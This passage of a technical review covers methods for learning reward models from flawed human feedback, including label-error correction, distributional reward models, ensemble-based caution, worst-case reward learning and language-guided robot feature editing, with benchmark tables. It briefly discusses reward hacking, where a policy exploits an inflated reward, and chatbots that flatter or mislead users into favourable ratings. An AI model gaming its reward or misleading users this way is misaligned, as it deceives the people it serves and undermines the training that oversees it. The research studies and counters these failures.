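If μ and ν both equal e, these reduce to the formula for a single flip rate. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 30% of bad flattering answers and a thumbs-down to 5% of good ones. The recorded label then gets a weight of 1.08 after a thumbs-up and 1.46 after a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down gets more weight because users rarely give one to a good flattering answer. Unlike a single flip rate, this correction can handle some systematic errors if the trusted labels reveal them. It fails if users are more likely to approve of bad flattering answers than of good ones, because μ + ν is then greater than 1.

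The team tested CleanRM on three datasets, treating the original labels as correct. They kept 5% of the training labels as the trusted set and reversed some of the others, with a probability that depended on another reward model's score for the answer. The table shows R², which measures how well the trained models predicted the original labels of new answers. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

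| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM's performance depended heavily on estimating a separate error rate for each answer. With a single rate, it did worse than SelectiveRM, which uses no trusted labels. With separate rates, it had the best R² of the methods tested, though several others had a lower average absolute error. The gains extended to a Qwen model trained on the reward models' scores. Its result on HarmBench, a safety test, was 0.67 with an ordinarily trained reward model, 0.73 with SelectiveRM and 0.79 with CleanRM.

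The method's weak point is the trusted set, which Pan and colleagues suggest collecting through expert checks or repeated annotation. Repeated annotation can remove random errors, but if annotators share a preference for flattery, their majority vote will have the same bias. The method also applies only to ratings of single answers, and they leave comparisons to future work.

Some labels that look wrong may reflect a real difference in taste. In one of the paper's examples, one reply offers practical help and the other offers empathy. The paper assumes that the true preference is for practical help, so it counts a vote for empathy as an error. If some users want empathy, correcting their labels removes their preference from the data.

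### Predicting disagreement

Distributional reward models keep this disagreement by predicting a range of opinions about each answer. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the reward for an answer follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An annotator's preference between answers A and B depends on the difference between their rewards. If the two rewards are independent, this difference has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B². A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training brings the predicted shares of these verdicts as close as possible to the annotators' actual verdicts.

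Suppose two answers, A and B, have the same mean reward. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If both are 1.5, it predicts that only 19% will, while 24% will significantly prefer A and 24% will significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model can only assign a reward gap of zero in both cases. During training, Zhang and colleagues also allow the two rewards to be correlated, because annotators tend to judge similar answers alike.

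They tested the models on pairs that several people had labelled. Accuracy is the share of annotators' preferences that a model predicted correctly. AUROC again measures how often a model ranked a pair that strongly divided annotators as more divisive than one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
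| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread, earlier method by Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted shares of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new method detected divided opinions better than the Bradley–Terry model, without losing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 0.16 in AUROC, but part of this gain arises because standard models score below chance. The best distributional models beat chance by 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.15 on HelpSteer2. When comparing a divisive case with a non-divisive one, they still ranked the two the wrong way round about 35% to 40% of the time, so a developer could not rely on them to find every divisive answer.

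The model in the last row can help check automatic tests. The researchers used it to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench. In 21 of them, the models' answers differed over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's automatic judge preferred the compliant answer every time. The paper does not train a policy on distributional rewards, so it leaves open how a chatbot should act on a predicted disagreement. A wide spread also doesn't show whether annotators have different values or were careless, and the spread will be narrow if they all make the same mistake.

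### Caution when reward models disagree

A reward model can also be uncertain because it has seen too little data. Developers can measure this by training an ensemble, a group of reward models with different random settings, and checking how much their scores for an answer vary. Banerjee and colleagues use this variance to make policy training more cautious. For each answer y, the policy tries to maximise

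r̂(y) − σ²(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where r̂ is the ensemble's average score, σ² is the variance of the scores, π is the new policy's probability of giving the answer and π₀ is the original policy's. The second term is a KL penalty that grows with the ensemble's disagreement.

Suppose the original policy gives two answers equally often. The first scores 3 with a variance of 4, and the second scores 2 with a variance of 0.5. With an ordinary KL penalty (σ² = 1 for both answers), the policy would learn to give the first answer 73% of the time. With the variance-weighted penalty, it would do so only 28% of the time.

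In a simulation with three options, the worst option also had the least certain score. Over 1,000 sets of random scores, 39% of the policies produced by an ordinary method were worse than the original, compared with 0.15% for the cautious method. When the researchers trained GPT-2, Qwen and Mistral models, the cautious method also gave more consistent results across training runs.

The theory behind the method assumes that scoring errors are independent and average zero. Errors that come from the human model violate this assumption because every member of the ensemble makes them. When raters favour long answers, for example, every model can learn that a long answer is half a unit better than a short one when it is really half a unit worse. If the models' estimates of this gap vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of ten models will typically be within about 0.06 of the wrong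 value. More data will make the models agree more closely, which further weakens the penalty on long answers. An ensemble would reveal the problem only if its members made different assumptions about raters, for example if some allowed for a bias towards length.

The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards when the models in an ensemble disagree or when annotators do. Singha explicitly assumes that larger scoring errors come with greater uncertainty, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a reward that is far too high. However, the annotators were simulated. If real users shared a liking for flattery, it would cause little disagreement among annotators or models, so the method would hardly discount rewards for flattery.

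### Preparing for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider every reward function that fits the feedback (the feasible set), not just those that an ensemble happens to find. They propose choosing the action x that minimises the largest possible loss:

min over x of [ max over R in the feasible set of Loss(R, x) ]

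In the example of the robot carrying a cup, the slow route earns 9 points on average if lateness is a minor fault and 1 if it is a serious one. The fast route earns 5 in both cases. If the robot always takes the same route, it could lose an average of 4 points compared with the better route. Picking a route at random each time reduces this worst average loss to 2 points, which is the loss in both cases. Asking the person how much lateness matters could eliminate it.

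Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the approach with a simulated person, Alice, who likes some objects on a road more than others. A program estimates how strongly she prefers one way of driving to another. After six pieces of feedback, this value could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so she might prefer either one. The midpoint, 0.20, can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary value from the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39.

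The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set. In the paper's version for error-free comparisons, a single misclick can exclude the true reward, and the program would then optimize for the worst case among candidates that are all wrong. Allowing for mistakes keeps more candidates in the set but weakens the guarantee.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

Different kinds of feedback often leave different questions open, so combining them can reduce ambiguity. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, in which a person halts the robot. They treat all four as evidence about the same reward function R:

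P(R | all feedback) ∝ P(R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(ratings | R) × P(stops | R)

Each kind of feedback has its own human model. Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and ratings depend on which of several thresholds a behaviour's total reward passes. For stops, the chance that the person intervenes at a given moment is 1 − exp(−λD), where D is the reward lost through recent mistakes and λ measures how strict the person is. If λ is 0.1 and the robot has lost 5 points of reward through recent mistakes, the chance is 39%.

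Multiplying the probabilities means developers don't have to choose a weight for each kind of feedback. The weight depends on the reliability assumed in each human model. An exact calculation is impractical, so MAVRL trains a neural network to predict an average and a variance for the reward of each action. On small grids, this took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 for a standard sampling method, and the resulting policies did as well or better.

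The researchers then tested what happens when the models of how people give feedback are wrong. In two grid tasks, they simulated people who were less reliable than the program assumed, or who stopped the robot more or less readily than it assumed. When they altered only the comparisons, ratings or stops, the combined method kept at least 90% of its normal performance. Methods that relied on a single kind of feedback sometimes kept as little as 10%. When the researchers altered the demonstrations, the combined method kept only 38% to 50%. Altering all four kinds at once reduced performance by about as much.

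The program had only one demonstration in each grid, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. It treated every step of that demonstration as the choice of a reliable expert, so one erratic demonstration could outweigh hundreds of other signals. Estimating the person's reliability from the data, which Baur and colleagues say their method allows, might reduce this problem.

The advantage of combining different kinds of feedback also depends on the task. When the researchers fixed the total amount of feedback, a single informative kind often did better than a mixture on the grids. In harder control tasks, mixtures matched or beat the best single kind.

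These tests mostly varied how noisy the simulated people were and did not include a mistake that affects every kind of feedback in the same direction. For example, someone who cannot see that a robot has damaged an object may rate the robot highly, prefer its behaviour in a comparison and see no reason to stop it. The rating model also assumes fixed thresholds, so it would misread people who become stricter as the robot improves, which COACH's interpretation of praise suggests people do.

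### When none of the robot's explanations fits

All of these methods choose among the goals the system can represent. Suppose a robot carrying coffee can represent only two things a person might care about, the height of the cup and the speed of the arm. The person pushes the arm sideways, away from a laptop. The robot cannot represent the distance to the laptop, but ordinary Bayesian learning still requires the probabilities of its candidate goals to add up to 1. If the push also lowered the arm slightly, the robot may infer that the person wants the cup lower.

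In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) designed a robot that checks how well its candidate goals explain a correction. If none explains it well, the robot treats the correction as largely irrelevant and learns less from it. For example, someone who only wanted the robot to carry a cup lower would push its arm straight down, so that goal doesn't explain a sideways push well.

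The effect is like lowering the rationality coefficient, β. Suppose the robot considers two goals equally likely, and a push fits one of them better by one unit of reward. The push raises the probability of that goal from 50% to 88% if β is 2, but only to 55% if β is 0.2.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on recorded human corrections and in a study in which people physically corrected a robot arm. The method reduced the number of unintended lessons the robot learned. But learning less from a push doesn't teach the robot that the person was protecting the laptop. The robot may also ignore a clumsy push towards a goal it could have learned, or misinterpret a push that happens to fit one of its wrong goals well.

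Language can help the robot find the missing goal. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system called FLEX, which uses a language model to change the list of features that a robot considers. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX makes up to three changes:

- It adds a missing feature, such as the distance to the laptop.
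- It broadens a feature that is too specific, for example from laptops to all electronic devices.
- It removes irrelevant features, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each remaining feature matters. In seven simulated navigation tasks, FLEX achieved 91% to 100% of the possible reward, compared with 59% to 100% for a method that could only add features.

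Twelve people also typed corrections for a simulated robot arm. They gave FLEX higher ratings for task performance, understanding of their intentions and avoidance of unintended effects than they gave the method that only added features. The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX recovered the intended rewards.

The study assigned participants their goals, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. These goals match common sense, which the language model has already learned. The paper acknowledges that FLEX fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. Someone may want to protect a particular laptop but not care about the old phone next to it, and FLEX might wrongly protect both. It also ignores how strong a preference is, so "stay even further away" does not make distance more important.

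### Results with real and simulated errors

Simulated errors let researchers measure how well a method recovers the correct reward, but they decide what those errors look like. The table shows where the errors came from in the main tests.

| Method | Source of the feedback | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric losses | Labels from people and AI | Random flips, plus unknown errors already in the labels |
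| SelectiveRM and CleanRM | Labels from people and AI | Flips made by a program |
| Distributional reward models | Several annotators for each pair | Real disagreement |
| MAVRL | Simulated people | Changes to the simulated people's behaviour |
| Bobu and colleagues' robot | People pushing a robot arm | Goals that the robot could not represent |
| FLEX | People typing corrections | Features that were missing, too narrow or irrelevant |

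The largest improvements came from simulations. When a program reversed some of the labels in HelpSteer, CleanRM raised R² from below zero to 0.343. The label-correction test closest to ordinary human errors used HH-RLHF without added flips, and there the sigmoid loss gained only 1.3 percentage points over DPO. These figures use different measures, so they do not show exactly how much of the benefit disappears with real people. Without trusted labels for HH-RLHF, we also can't tell how many of its human errors the sigmoid loss overcame.

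SelectiveRM and CleanRM have not been tested on the noisiest human datasets. Pan and colleagues chose three datasets in which Cleanlab had flagged few labels, because they needed reliable labels for testing. Errors in datasets with many more flagged labels, such as HH-RLHF and SHP, could follow patterns that the simulated flips did not include.

Delayed ratings could provide a more realistic test. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, people rated a chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the task's requirement. Researchers could treat the first ratings as noisy and a small sample of the later ones as trusted, then test whether CleanRM predicts the remaining later ratings. This test would use errors people made because a chatbot misled them, although the later ratings would still miss any harm they never discovered.
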